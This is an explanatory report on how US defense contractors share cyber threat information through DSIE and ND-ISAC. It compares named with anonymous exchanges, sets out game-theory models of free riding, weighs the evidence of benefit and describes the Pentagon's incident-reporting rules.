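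Companies also worry about lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. If a contractor told its peers on March 4 that an intruder was in its network, a customer who later sued could use the message to show that the contractor knew by that date. A non-disclosure agreement does not override a court order. Leaving the company's name off the message would make it harder to find in other members' files, but the company would still have its own copy.

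In 2015, Congress gave companies some legal protection for sharing threat information. For *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (2018), Sedenberg and Dempsey interviewed 16 security practitioners and experts and found no evidence that the law had increased sharing. They argue that Congress concentrated on liability and neglected reputation, reciprocity and the quality of the information.

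### Members who only take

Named sharing also makes it easier to notice a member that takes information without contributing any. Economists call this free riding, and it can cause an exchange to fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, the food industry's ISAC shut down because its members did not share enough.

A simple repeated game shows when sharing can last. In each round, each of *n* companies decides whether to post what it knows. A company that posts loses *c*, which includes staff time and the risk of embarrassment. Each post is worth *b* to every other company. When everyone posts, each company gains (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* per round.

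A company that stays silent still receives the others' posts and saves *c*. With probability *q*, however, the others catch it and exclude it permanently. It then loses its gain from all later rounds. Companies care less about the future than about the present, so a gain in the next round is worth only *d* times as much as the same gain now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. All later rounds together are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) times one round's gain. A company has no reason to stay silent if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

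*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) × [(*n* − 1)*b* − *c*] ≥ *c*,

or, solving for *q*,

*q* ≥ *c*(1 − *d*) / (*d*[(*n* − 1)*b* − *c*]).

With 12 companies, *b* = 1 and *c* = 5, each company receives posts worth 11 and gives up 5 to share, for a gain of 6 per round. Sharing holds only if the group catches a silent member at least 83 percent of the time when *d* is 0.5, or 9 percent of the time when *d* is 0.9. Below a *d* of about 0.45, the companies would not keep sharing even if the group caught every silent member.

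Patience matters a lot here, and defense contractors have reason to be patient because they work on the same programs for decades and expect to keep meeting the same competitors and attackers. A company that planned to sell its defense business next year would have a much lower *d*.

The model's assumptions favor sharing in some respects. For example, it treats every post as new, but companies facing the same attacker will often report the same things. If overlap reduced the value of the other 11 posts from 11 to 7, the required *q* at *d* = 0.9 would triple to 28 percent. At *d* = 0.5, no level of detection would be enough.

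The model also assumes that the group never punishes an honest member by mistake. In practice, a silent company may have nothing to report. If an honest company has a 5 percent chance of being expelled in each round, and new members keep the group at 12, membership is worth less. At *d* = 0.9, the group must then catch free riders 18 percent of the time instead of 9.

When reports carry names, members can easily see who never contributes, but a company can post regularly and still withhold its most useful information. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a member that contributes indicators too old to use. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) proposes judging members by the quality of their indicators as well as the quantity. Members of a named exchange can do this informally because they know whose reports have helped them. An exchange with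 anonymous reports could do it too if its staff knew who sent each report and kept count of the useful ones.

Fear of leaks can turn a willing contributor into a free rider. A leak does more damage when the report is signed, because outsiders learn whose network is vulnerable. Even a company that trusts every other member could suffer a leak from the exchange itself. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT, a government-sponsored center that collected reports of software flaws. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of giving information about vulnerabilities to third parties, including potential competitors, and cut ties with it. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

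It is not known whether ND-ISAC excludes members that fail to contribute. The ISAO Standards Organization published a description of DSIE that calls members "committed to jointly and actively engaging" in efforts that benefit all of them, which suggests that they are expected to contribute but have no quota. According to Sedenberg and Dempsey, the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security software companies, requires its members to contribute every day. That suits companies whose products detect attacks constantly, but a small parts manufacturer might go months without finding anything new.

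### What economists have made of sharing between rivals

Economists have asked since the early 2000s whether competitors would share security information voluntarily. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analyzed two firms that can each benefit from part of the other's security spending. If both share information, each can reach the same level of security for less money. But each would do even better by using the other's information and withholding its own. Without a further incentive to share, both firms withhold information and spend too little on security.

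Gordon and colleagues assume that neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach. They note that a firm that did gain would have another reason to withhold information. The assumption is questionable for contractors competing for the same aircraft program, although a breach at a rival can expose designs that the two companies share.

Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic. In their model, two competing firms choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing makes customers more confident, which increases demand and reduces the pressure to cut prices. When one firm shares more, the other has an incentive to do the same. The benefits are greater for larger firms and for firms whose products are close substitutes.

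DSIE seems to fit this pattern, since its founders were large, competing contractors. But the match may be a coincidence, because the model relies on customers responding to better security, while DSIE's exchanges are confidential and its members sell mainly to one government customer under negotiated contracts. The Congressional Research Service also notes that firms with similar products have more to gain from sharing but may share less because they compete more fiercely.

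*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies the same kind of repeated game as above. In one example, each firm gains a fixed amount from every other firm that shares and loses a fixed amount by sharing. If the firms meet only once, none of them shares. If they meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost complete sharing, even when they sometimes miss a firm that cheats or accuse an honest one.

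They prove this for two arrangements. In one, an outside monitor such as a government agency or a research group publishes an imperfect rating of each firm's honesty. In the other, there is no monitor, and the firms tell each other whom they suspect. The second arrangement requires at least three firms and, to prevent false accusations, a rule that what a firm says about others must not affect its own future benefits. This arrangement is closer to a named exchange, whose members can compare impressions of one another.

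Punishment can also be milder than permanent exclusion. Naghizadeh and Liu analyze a two-firm case in which a firm under suspicion receives less in later rounds and the other firm receives more. This adjustment can be smaller when monitoring is better. An exchange might similarly give poor contributors slower or less detailed reports.

The proof shows that sharing is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that companies will manage it. Staying silent is also stable in the same repeated game, since no company gains by being the only one to talk. This may be why it mattered that DSIE grew out of a group that was already sharing and only had to keep it going.

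All three papers are mathematical arguments, not studies of real exchanges. They agree that companies need some reason to contribute beyond the general benefit, but none shows that members must know each other's names.

### The banks' anonymous exchange

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) made the opposite choice about names. It had 7,000 members in October 2017, according to Sedenberg and Dempsey. Unlike ND-ISAC, it publishes detailed *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022 and allow a comparison on several points.

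| | ND-ISAC | FS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Do members see who supplied a report? | Generally yes | Not in alerts, unless the source agrees |
| Label when the source chooses none | Not public | Amber |
| Who may receive Amber information | Members only | Members' staff who need it, and service providers with a contractual duty of confidentiality |
| Duty to contribute | None published | None; members share voluntarily |
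| Duties of former members | Not public | Amber and Red restrictions continue |
| When a court demands information | Not public | The recipient tries to warn FS-ISAC in advance, if the law allows |
| Penalties | Not public | Possible loss of membership and remaining annual fees for breaking antitrust rules |

FS-ISAC's staff provide much of the assurance that ND-ISAC members get from knowing who sent a report. When a bank submits a report, an automated system confirms who sent it and extracts the indicators. Software and analysts compare these with earlier reports and other sources, and FS-ISAC then publishes an alert without the bank's name. In the earlier example, such checks might raise the probability that an address is malicious from 0.6 to more than 2/3, and the recipient could then block it without knowing who reported it.

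This takes time and staff. FS-ISAC can spread the cost over thousands of members, but ND-ISAC had only eight employees in 2024. A small exchange may find it cheaper to show members the source and let them judge it themselves. Software does not seem to explain the difference, since NC4 supplied exchange systems to both DSIE and FS-ISAC in 2015.

FS-ISAC members can also talk through a chat service and email lists, but the rules do not similarly guarantee anonymity there. In 2016, eight of the largest American banks reportedly formed a smaller group for sharing and cooperation. Like the large defense contractors, they evidently wanted a smaller circle because anonymity in the general alerts did not meet all their needs.

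FS-ISAC's published antitrust rules forbid members to discuss such things as prices and business plans, and FS-ISAC can end a company's membership and keep its fees for breaking them. The confidentiality rules require members to protect information, report any loss of it and return it on request, but set no specific penalty for a leak. Disputes go to binding arbitration, and the parties generally may not reveal even that a case exists. Other members might therefore never learn that FS-ISAC had punished a company for leaking, which weakens the deterrent.

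The rules also do not punish free riding. FS-ISAC gives members a small incentive to contribute, since approval to join the committees that set its cyber threat level depends partly on how much a member has shared. Information that is already public counts as a submission only if the member can connect it to events at its own firm. FS-ISAC can therefore tell who contributes, though the banks that read its alerts cannot.

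No one has directly tested whether named or anonymous sharing works better. ND-ISAC says named sharing builds trust, while a Pentagon official quoted by ExecutiveGov says anonymity does so at DCISE. Both could be right, since a contractor may confide in a few analysts it has known for years and still want its name kept from hundreds of strangers.

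## What members exchange and what is known about its value

ND-ISAC's members share lists of malicious addresses, and they also tell each other how attackers work, how to contain an attack and which security products are worth having. They also agree on positions about government rules. How they share information depends partly on how long it stays useful, which ranges from days to years.

### What members share

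| Material | Example | When it loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | A command-and-control server's address or a file's fingerprint | When the attacker changes servers or alters the file, often within days or weeks |
| Attackers' methods | How an intruder gets from one computer to the next | When the attacker learns another way, which may take months or years |
| Ways of containing an attack | Which evidence to copy before disconnecting a machine | When attackers adapt or companies replace their systems |
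| Experience with security products | Settings that help a product catch more intrusions | When the vendor changes the product |
| Positions on regulation | A joint comment on a draft Pentagon rule | When the government changes the rule |

The order is approximate, but it fits the three emails Lockheed Martin received in March 2009. The attackers changed the key they used to hide their files but kept the same method.

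*Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018) notes that sharing within a community can directly affect how fast its members react to a threat. If, for example, the chance that an attacker still uses an address halves every five days, a company that receives the address after one day has an 87 percent chance that it is still in use. After ten days, the chance is only 25 percent. If a method of attack has a half-life of a year, the same ten-day delay reduces its value by only 2 percent. Members therefore need to post addresses at once, but they can discuss methods at the next meeting.

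An old address can still be useful for searching past records, even if the intruder has since moved to another server.

Many attack methods are public knowledge. At a Senate hearing in March 2019, William LaPlante of MITRE said that people had outlined about 150 steps that attackers use, and that MITRE published such information for defenders (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Cybersecurity Responsibilities of the Defense Industrial Base*, 2019). ND-ISAC's members can get a general catalog like this without a confidential exchange, but they need one to learn which of those steps an intruder used against another contractor last week and which defenses failed.

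Experience with products is worth sharing because testing is expensive and many members need the same tools. ND-ISAC's *Working Groups* describes an annual survey of members' tools and a group that exchanges settings for Splunk, a program for searching computer logs. An older version of the page lists a remote-access group that wanted members to have a "single voice" when asking vendors for improvements. Some of this advice also reaches outsiders, as in ND-ISAC's *NDISAC Webinar Discusses User Authentication Solutions for DIB Suppliers* (2019), which offered any defense supplier a free session on login security.

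A policy group drafts comments on proposed rules and provides an official ND-ISAC position on how to meet them. This work overlaps with that of the sector coordinating council. Contractors have a practical reason to compare their readings of the rules. Michael MacKay of Progeny Systems, a contractor with just under 500 employees, told the senators that his company worked for dozens of military programs, each of which might interpret the same security requirements slightly differently.

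### The portal, the meetings and the working groups

Members post urgent reports on a secure online portal. According to NC4 (2015), the systems it ran for DSIE's portal carried members' reports, raw indicators and broader threat analysis. DSIE told the ISAO Standards Organization that its members shared information as part of their daily work. An analyst investigating a suspicious file, for example, can post its fingerprint without first writing a full report.

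Analysts also meet in person to discuss attacks in more detail. According to DSIE's *Defense Security Exchange Celebrates Milestone* (2017), two conferences in 2016 drew more than 300 people in all, and over 60 security executives attended a separate two-day summit. About 450 analysts from 74 companies were active in the exchange, few enough for regular participants to get to know many of the others.

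ND-ISAC offers less experienced companies analyst training, exercises and mentoring by established security teams. ND-ISAC does not say how many companies have mentors. MacKay's testimony is some evidence that such help is useful, though his example came from the Navy. Progeny had a two-day mock audit with outside experts, which he called "eye-opening and invaluable." He thought regular sessions like this would probably help contractors more than anything else the Pentagon could offer.

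The working groups deal with problems that take longer to solve. Members can propose new ones, which ND-ISAC's staff review and its board approves. Each has its own space on the portal for discussion and documents. The current list has 14 groups, including one on AI, and three of them show how varied the work is:

- **Insider threat.** This group reviews intelligence from members and other sources, and develops ways to respond. It concentrates on risks rather than particular attackers. An employee who copies thousands of drawings before resigning leaves no malicious server to block, so companies have to compare warning signs and procedures instead.
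- **Red team.** A red team attacks its own company's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The group discusses how to imitate real adversaries, automate attacks, repeat them after repairs and report the results. It also covers ethics. If one member describes how an intruder crossed its network, another member's red team can try the same route and see whether anyone notices.
- **Small and medium business.** Members compare problems and solutions so that each company does not have to do the same work alone. The group also gives small companies a collective voice, because the government hears less from them than from the largest contractors.

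The list of groups and their purposes is good evidence of what members care about, but ND-ISAC does not describe how often the groups meet or what they have produced.

### How one report can expose two servers

The following intrusion is invented, but it uses ordinary techniques. Firms A and B make parts for the same military aircraft.

1. On Monday morning, an engineer at A receives an email inviting her to an aerospace conference. She is suspicious of the attached document and sends it to the security team.
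2. An analyst opens the document on an isolated computer. It installs a program that contacts an unfamiliar server every 20 minutes. The analyst records the server's address and computes the program's fingerprint.
3. That afternoon, A posts the address and fingerprint on the portal under its own name, with the label Amber. The analyst adds a few lines about the conference invitation, the 20-minute interval and the folder where the program hides.
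4. B blocks the address and searches its logs. It finds no file with the same fingerprint. However, one of its workstations contacted the server every 20 minutes for two days, six weeks earlier, and then stopped.
5. B's analyst checks the folder that A described and finds a slightly altered version of the program. It had installed a second program, which contacts a different server once a night.
6. B copies the evidence, disconnects the workstation and posts the second server's address on Tuesday.
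7. A blocks the second server and searches its own logs for it, but finds no sign of contact.

A had already caught the email, but by reporting it, A learned about a server that the attacker might have used against it next time. B found an intruder who had been in its network for six weeks.

A list of only the address and the fingerprint would have helped B much less. Changing even one character in a program gives it a new fingerprint, so the altered copy did not match. B would still have found the old contact with the server, but might have mistaken it for an employee's visit to a website. The regular interval showed that software was making the contact, and B used the folder to find the program. Without these details, B could have blocked the first server and closed the case while the second program kept running.

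B can also warn the others to look for nightly contact with the second server before they disconnect anything, because an intruder who loses one machine may switch to another that the company has not found yet. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* conjectures that such context is often as important as the indicators.

If the attacker had used a different server for each victim, B would have had to rely on A's description of the email and the folder. If B had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have found no trace of the first server.

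### What members and officials say about the benefit

The earliest public judgment of DSIE's sharing comes from a 2009 conference session, whose industry and government participants called it "very successful," according to NDIA's summary. Companies could learn where command-and-control servers were, block data theft and quickly identify hidden malware on their networks.

This is the most useful testimony about DSIE because it explains how sharing helped. But NDIA was DSIE's parent organization at the time, and the summary doesn't mention any particular intrusion or how many the companies found. The participants also wanted faster alerts and a better way to connect attacks on different companies.

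Later praise mostly comes from people with a stake in the exchange. In DSIE's *Defense Security Information Exchange Commemorates First ISAO Anniversary* (2016), board member Jay Weinstein called the exchange the "primary intelligence source for defense industry companies." NC4 claimed that its exchanges were "operationally proven" to reduce attacks. The claim covered more than 3,000 companies in many industries, and NC4 published no data with it. Defense Daily reported that an executive at Northrop Grumman, a founding member of DSIE, told a government workshop that contractors should share more because many of them faced the same hackers. The reported remarks did not include any results from sharing.

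Membership figures are better evidence. DSIE reported 70 member companies in 2016 and 74 in 2017, and ND-ISAC had more than 100 by March 2019, though its current membership pages give no count. These companies pay dues and assign skilled staff to the exchange, so they presumably expect something in return. But they may value the contacts, the help with regulations or the Pentagon's approval more than the threat reports. In 2024 the Pentagon advised all defense companies to join, which shows that an important customer thinks well of ND-ISAC, but the advice included no measurement of the benefit.

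ND-ISAC has not published how much it shares or how quickly, but the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3, 2023) reported that DCISE had shared more than 589,006 indicators and issued over 13,863 reports. These totals measure how much DCISE shares but not how useful the information is, since one address that leads a company to an intruder could be worth more than a hundred thousand stale ones.

The Senate hearing in March 2019 offers limited support. John Luddy of the Aerospace Industries Association said that "certainly at the higher levels," companies did a good job of exchanging information and working out how to meet the threat. MacKay said that sharing lessons with peers was "quite effective," though he thought contractors needed more help than that. Neither man gave figures, and no one at the hearing named DSIE or ND-ISAC.

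Luddy also warned that sharing could suffer if the Pentagon used companies' security as a factor in awarding contracts. A company would then have a reason to hide a weakness from competitors that might use it to win business.

Other witnesses described serious problems among smaller companies. Christopher Peters, a consultant who had visited more than 200 small and medium-sized manufacturers in two years, said these companies often did not understand the threats, much less what to do about them. Both his account and Luddy's could be true if large contractors share information well with one another but little of the benefit reaches their suppliers.

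LaPlante said he could measure a radar's performance, but not how much more secure a company had become after taking some precaution. Without such a measure, it is hard to judge the value of any exchange, including ND-ISAC.

Early praise for such programs deserves caution, as a government pilot shows. In 2011 the Pentagon began using classified information to protect about 20 defense companies. Miles reported in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses* that, midway through the pilot's planned 90 days, the deputy defense secretary said it had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. The Pentagon then commissioned a study from Carnegie Mellon University, which found more mixed results. Some of the government's signatures, or patterns for recognizing malicious code, had been "stale when deployed," according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is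 mixed, study finds*. The study also found that the program could particularly help companies with weaker defenses. It did not evaluate DSIE, and there seems to be no comparable public study of DSIE or ND-ISAC.

The public evidence therefore cannot show how many intrusions ND-ISAC's members have stopped because of one another's reports, whether they suffer fewer thefts than similar companies outside it, or whether small members benefit as much as large ones. The evidence does make it plausible that members benefit, but by an unknown amount.

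### Why comparing members with non-members is difficult

Comparing breaches at member and non-member companies would be an obvious test of membership's value. Health-ISAC, the health industry's exchange, reports in *We found in almost every case ...* that companies with data breaches were rarely members. But the article also describes membership as evidence that a company is investing in security, and companies that invest more may have fewer breaches whether or not they join.

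Members could have fewer breaches than non-members because they are better funded, even if the exchange had no effect. Suppose well-funded companies have a 5 percent chance of a breach each year and poorly funded ones have a 15 percent chance. If 80 percent of members are well funded but only 20 percent of non-members are, the average chance is 7 percent for members, about half the 13 percent for non-members.

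For defense contractors, the comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction. Large prime contractors attract more skilled attackers, and an effective exchange helps its members find intrusions that other companies never notice, as in the example above, where sharing added a breach to B's record.

A better study would follow companies before and after they joined and compare the change with that at similar companies that stayed out. The Fox School of Business' *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* reports such a study of more than 3,000 American hospitals from 2010 to 2015, which found that joining an exchange of patient records reduced the likelihood of a breach by 35 percent. That result cannot be applied to ND-ISAC because the hospitals were sharing medical records, not warnings about attackers. Repeating the method for ND-ISAC would require its members' names, the dates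 they joined and a reasonably complete record of their breaches, none of which is public.

ND-ISAC could learn much more about the value of shared reports by asking members to note each time one led them to discover an intrusion. It could then publish the total without naming anyone.

### What researchers have measured elsewhere

Researchers have studied groups and suppliers whose data they could obtain. None of these closely resembles a confidential exchange among defense contractors, but the findings suggest when sharing adds new information.

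The closest comparison is a community that shares threat information through the MISP platform. As of February 2022, it had 1,908 member organizations, which had posted about 9.1 million indicators and related details since 2008. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022) found that about 75 percent of members had shared nothing with the whole community, and that a few supplied much of the material. Some of that 75 percent may have shared in private subgroups that the researchers could not observe. If ND-ISAC's pattern is similar, its number of members is a poor guide to how many sources of information it has.

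*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people that tried to block internet domains used in scams and attacks related to COVID-19. The group mostly collected information that the security industry already had. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified 58.4 percent of the domains on its list, but only 25.1 percent of those that were really about COVID-19, so the group added much more when it kept to its subject.

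It often failed to do so because it required strong confirmation of each submission from VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products. This kept false alarms low but excluded many domains that members had submitted. Only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the list concerned COVID-19. ND-ISAC would face the same problem if it accepted only addresses that commercial products already recognized. An address that an intruder has used against just two contractors could be very valuable to a third and unknown to everyone else.

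No single supplier of threat information sees everything. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) reports an earlier comparison of two leading commercial services, whose indicators hardly overlapped for the same 22 attackers. This small overlap leaves room for contractors to contribute what they see on their own networks, but also means an exchange is likely to miss a lot.

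Adding more sources does not always help, though. In 2024, the center that serves state and local governments reviewed its data. Federal sources supplied over 35 percent of it, but on average less than 2 percent of the federal material was both unique and shareable, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. *Beyond Free Riding* lists uniqueness as a quality of a good indicator, along with accuracy, relevance to the community and timeliness.

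There is also evidence that sharing information has practical effects. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, put specially marked network indicators into program files and tracked them through the security industry. Once information spread, someone almost always disrupted the threat. But some vendors shared only part of what they extracted from the files, which limited the benefit. The study concerned security companies, whose business is to act on such information, whereas a small manufacturer might receive the same indicator and have nobody available to block it.

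### Whether companies in one industry face the same attackers

An exchange is most useful when its members have attackers in common. Suppose 99 recipients each spend ten minutes checking a report, or 16.5 hours in total. If 20 percent of them face the same attacker, the report can help about 20 companies, or one for every 50 minutes of checking. If only 2 percent do, it can help about two companies, or one for every eight hours or so.

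ISACs assume that companies in one industry have enough in common to make this worthwhile. The telecommunications company Verizon challenged the assumption in a 2015 report, which called the usual practice of grouping companies by broad industry "less than optimal." Sundar and Mann (2016), in *Effective Regional Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, took up this objection for MITRE. They proposed that exchanges should consider what kind of attacker each member faces and how well prepared it is. They distinguished three groups:

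- Companies that mainly need to protect their websites and online services from disruption by attackers with simple tools.
- Companies that criminals attack for data they can turn into money.
- Companies with valuable designs or a special mission, which face patient and skilled spies.

A missile manufacturer may therefore have more to discuss with a pharmaceutical company that has valuable research than with the machine shop that makes its brackets. The machine shop might be more worried about criminals who lock its files and demand a ransom. Criminals can also use the same equipment against several industries at once. *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues) describes how different criminal ventures may use the same hijacked computer for spam, fake accounts and malicious hosting. Members of an exchange limited to defense companies would see only part of that activity.

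Sundar and Mann do not recommend putting all companies together, because differences between members make detailed sharing harder. An analyst who studies spies may want a long technical account of a new program, while a company with no analysts needs a short instruction. Sundar and Mann suggest three solutions. An exchange can admit only companies that face a similar threat, or it can accept a varied membership and collaborate in less detail. The most ambitious option is to form subgroups that share in detail and bring them together for meetings and exercises.

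They based their categories on interviews and qualitative research and acknowledge that the results need further testing. They did not compare how many attacks each arrangement stopped. But their argument helps explain why DSIE may have worked well at first. According to Christina Fowler of MITRE, who chaired DSIE's steering committee in 2017, its early members were mostly major contractors that dealt with advanced attackers every day. The industry group therefore also brought together companies that faced similar threats.

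Fowler said that the membership had since become "more broad and diverse." In 2024, ND-ISAC's executive director said that companies with business in finance, health, communications and chemicals also took part. These companies may notice attacks that the primes would miss, but they may also receive more irrelevant reports. ND-ISAC's working groups divide members mainly by technical problem or company size. If ND-ISAC no longer runs DSIE as a separate group, the companies that face the most capable spies may need another place to compare attacks in detail.

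## What stays among members and what goes to the government

In the earlier example, firm A caught a malicious email before it did damage, and firm B used A's warning to find an intruder who had been in its network for six weeks. Both told the other members of ND-ISAC. B probably also had to tell the Pentagon, while A could choose whether to.

### One intrusion through three channels

Suppose B's workstation held aircraft drawings that B's contract requires it to protect. The lawyers Patrizia and Hadley explain in *Cyberattack Reporting Rule for Federal Contractors Finalized* that a contractor has 72 hours to report an incident that has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on such information or on the system that holds it. If B found the intruder at ten on Tuesday morning, it would have until ten on Friday morning to report it.

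*Mandatory cyber incident reporting procedures*, a rule in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires B to file a report and work out which computers, data and user accounts the intruder compromised. B must send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center. It must also keep copies of the affected machines and its records of network traffic for at least 90 days, in case the Pentagon wants them. If B is a subcontractor, it must also report the intrusion to the company that hired it.

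Reporting has become slightly cheaper. Contractors used to need a digital certificate that cost about $175 a year, but the Department of Defense (2024) replaced it with an account in an online procurement system.

B can also use the Pentagon's voluntary program, in which each company signs a standard agreement with the government. DCISE handles the program's exchange of threat information, according to eCFR's *DoD's DIB CS Program*. The program accepts reports that the contract rules do not require, so A could send its malicious email and B could add its theory of how the intruder got in. DCISE removes the source's name before it warns the other participants.

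At ND-ISAC, by contrast, members generally see who supplied a report. Their non-disclosure agreement and the report's color label limit who they may share it with.

| | Contract report | Voluntary report to DCISE | Post to ND-ISAC, marked Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rules apply | The Pentagon's regulation and the contract | The Pentagon's regulation and an agreement with the government | ND-ISAC's agreement and the source's label |
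| What B sends | Evidence of the compromise, the malicious software and, on request, copies of machines | Whatever it thinks would help | Whatever it thinks would help |
| Whether A sends its email | Probably not required | If it chooses | If it chooses |
| Who knows that B is the source | The Pentagon, and the company that hired B if B is a subcontractor | The Pentagon | Generally, other members |
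| Who else may get the technical details | Participants in the voluntary program, without B's name, and others the Pentagon selects | The same | Members only |
| Who decides on further release | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | B |

The Pentagon has more freedom to pass on the contract report than the voluntary one. The rule treats the contract report as information created for the Pentagon, which may release it for any lawful government purpose, subject to other legal limits. For information not created for the Pentagon, the rule lists the permitted recipients and purposes. The recipients include organizations that the information may affect, experts who can help stop an attack, and law enforcement and counterintelligence investigators. In both cases, officials must try to release only as much identifying or proprietary information as the purpose requires.

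Without written permission, a company in the voluntary program may share information from the government only internally, with US citizens who need it, and may use it only on systems in the United States. If DCISE sent B the address of a third server, B could not post it on ND-ISAC's portal, even for members that also belong to the Pentagon's program. B's analysts therefore need to record where each address came from.

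A similar restriction applies in the other direction. ND-ISAC lets only members receive information marked Amber, so A could not forward B's post to DCISE without B's consent. But a label does not excuse a company from reporting an intrusion into its own network, so B has to report its intruder to the Pentagon even though it found the intruder through A's Amber post. B could probably do so without naming A, since the rule requires information about B's systems.

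### What probably stays among members

ND-ISAC does not publish a list of what its members keep from the government, so outsiders have to infer most of it from the rules.

Early suspicions are a likely example. An analyst who notices odd traffic can ask other members whether they have seen it before anyone knows of an intrusion. The duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, but it covers potential harm, so the company can't wait for proof of damage. A suspicion about a machine that holds protected drawings might therefore stay among members for only a day or two, while one about a machine with nothing sensitive on it could stay there permanently.

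Members can also be more candid with each other than with the government about why their defenses failed. The Pentagon can obtain copies of B's machines and may be able to reconstruct what the intruder did. The rule does not require B to report that its staff had ignored an alarm for a month, although the Pentagon's online form may include questions that go beyond the rule. B's analyst could tell A about the alarm by phone. DSIE's leaders credited their group's success to confidentiality and personal relationships, which suggests that members have such conversations, but nobody has published one.

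The evidence is better that opinions of security products stay among members, who exchange them through channels such as ND-ISAC's annual survey of tools. Neither the reporting rule nor the voluntary program's rule requires companies to tell the Pentagon what they think of a product. But this is still only indirect evidence, since a contractor could mention a bad product to an official at any time.

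ND-ISAC's rules protect the identity of a company that shares information. This protection matters most to companies like A that aren't required to report anything. The Pentagon will learn about the intrusion at B from B, but it may never learn that A received the malicious email or that A's warning exposed the intruder.

ND-ISAC may also give the government some of its members' information with the names removed. How much it passes on, if any, is unclear.

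### The 2009 proposals to connect the two exchanges

In 2009, DCISE was still a Pentagon pilot, and DSIE was a committee of the industry's sector coordinating council. Participants from industry and government at a conference that year wanted to connect the two. According to NDIA, they made three related proposals:

- The government coordinating council, which is the officials' counterpart to the industry council, should set up a cyber group to work with DSIE. The group would look for links between attacks on different companies, so that it could warn others in time to stop the next one.
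- The two sides should examine whether the Cyber Crime Center could belong to the government council. Membership would give the center access to DSIE's information.
- DCISE should use DSIE's model or build it into its own system. The participants praised DSIE's non-disclosure agreements as a way to build trust.

The first proposal had a good argument in its favor. If three contractors each report one strange email, an analyst who sees all three may recognize a campaign that none of the companies could see alone. An official with access to classified reports might recognize it sooner.

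But giving the Cyber Crime Center access would have changed what members agreed to when they joined DSIE. An analyst who admitted a mistake to other contractors would also have been admitting it to part of the company's largest customer. NDIA's summary proposes a non-disclosure process for exchanges with DCISE, but it does not say which DSIE reports the center could see, whether contracting officials could learn of them, or whether DSIE's members agreed to the idea.

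The two sides kept talking, and a partnership with DSIE was on the agenda of their joint meeting in April 2010. DCISE later became a permanent part of the Pentagon's program, which now resembles DSIE in some ways. Each company signs a standard agreement, and the program encourages companies to send information that would help other participants as well as the government. However, DCISE did not adopt DSIE's practice of telling participants who supplied each report.

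It is unclear whether the Cyber Crime Center ever gained access to DSIE's information. The current rules on incident reports and the voluntary program do not provide for such access, but the two sides could have made a private arrangement. They had personal ties by 2018, when ND-ISAC hired the center's former executive director to run its staff.

### Why a company might hold back

Contractors worry about reporting to the Pentagon mainly because it decides which companies get contracts. John Luddy warned the Senate that companies might share less if the Pentagon judged bidders on their security. His warning applies even more directly to what companies tell the Pentagon than to what they tell competitors. The government must protect information that identifies a contractor, but the reporting rule does not expressly forbid officials from considering a report when they choose a supplier. Other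 laws or policies may restrict this.

Companies also worry about the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A contractor could be liable if it bills the Pentagon while falsely stating that it meets the security requirements. If it then reports an intrusion, investigators may look into its security and discover that the statement was false.

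But this is a poor reason to skip a mandatory report. Bureauify's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting for Government Contractors*, a commercial guide, warns that a company that misses the deadline may lose its contract and face liability under the False Claims Act. A company that hides a reportable intrusion therefore risks a second violation. The act is a better reason to be careful about what a company volunteers, such as an email admitting that it never installed a required program. Sending that email to other contractors instead would not make it safe, because lawyers could still demand a copy in a lawsuit, and the act rewards private individuals, including employees, who successfully sue on the government's behalf.

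Public records requests are a smaller risk. Anyone, including a competitor or a journalist, can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the reporting rule acknowledges that these may include information from contractors. The government must notify the company that supplied the information. The law also exempts confidential business information, so many requests for technical details would probably fail. ND-ISAC is a private organization, so the public has no such right to its files.

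The Pentagon may pass a contractor's information to law enforcement, and the contractor may fear that an inquiry into its attacker will lead regulators or investigators to examine its own conduct. But giving law enforcement this information can also lead to the attackers' arrest. To build its case against the businessman Su Bin, the FBI needed evidence of what his group had taken from contractors.

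In 2014, a Pentagon official said that contractors had become less worried that sharing could hurt their profits, and that trust had noticeably improved since the voluntary program began in 2007, according to Nextgov's *Increased trust boosts Pentagon-industry info sharing*. This is weak evidence, because the official spoke anonymously to an audience of contractors and government employees, and the Pentagon wanted more companies to share. But it is consistent with another official's view that anonymity builds trust at DCISE.

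### What the government can add

The government may already know about an attacker's equipment from intelligence that companies can't see. If B reports the attacker's second server, an official might recognize the address from a classified report and know of three others the same group uses. The Cyber Crime Center can also analyze malicious software for companies that lack the skill. One of the officials Nextgov quoted said that after a contractor reported such software, the Pentagon could reply with an analysis and a set of indicators to load into the company's security systems.

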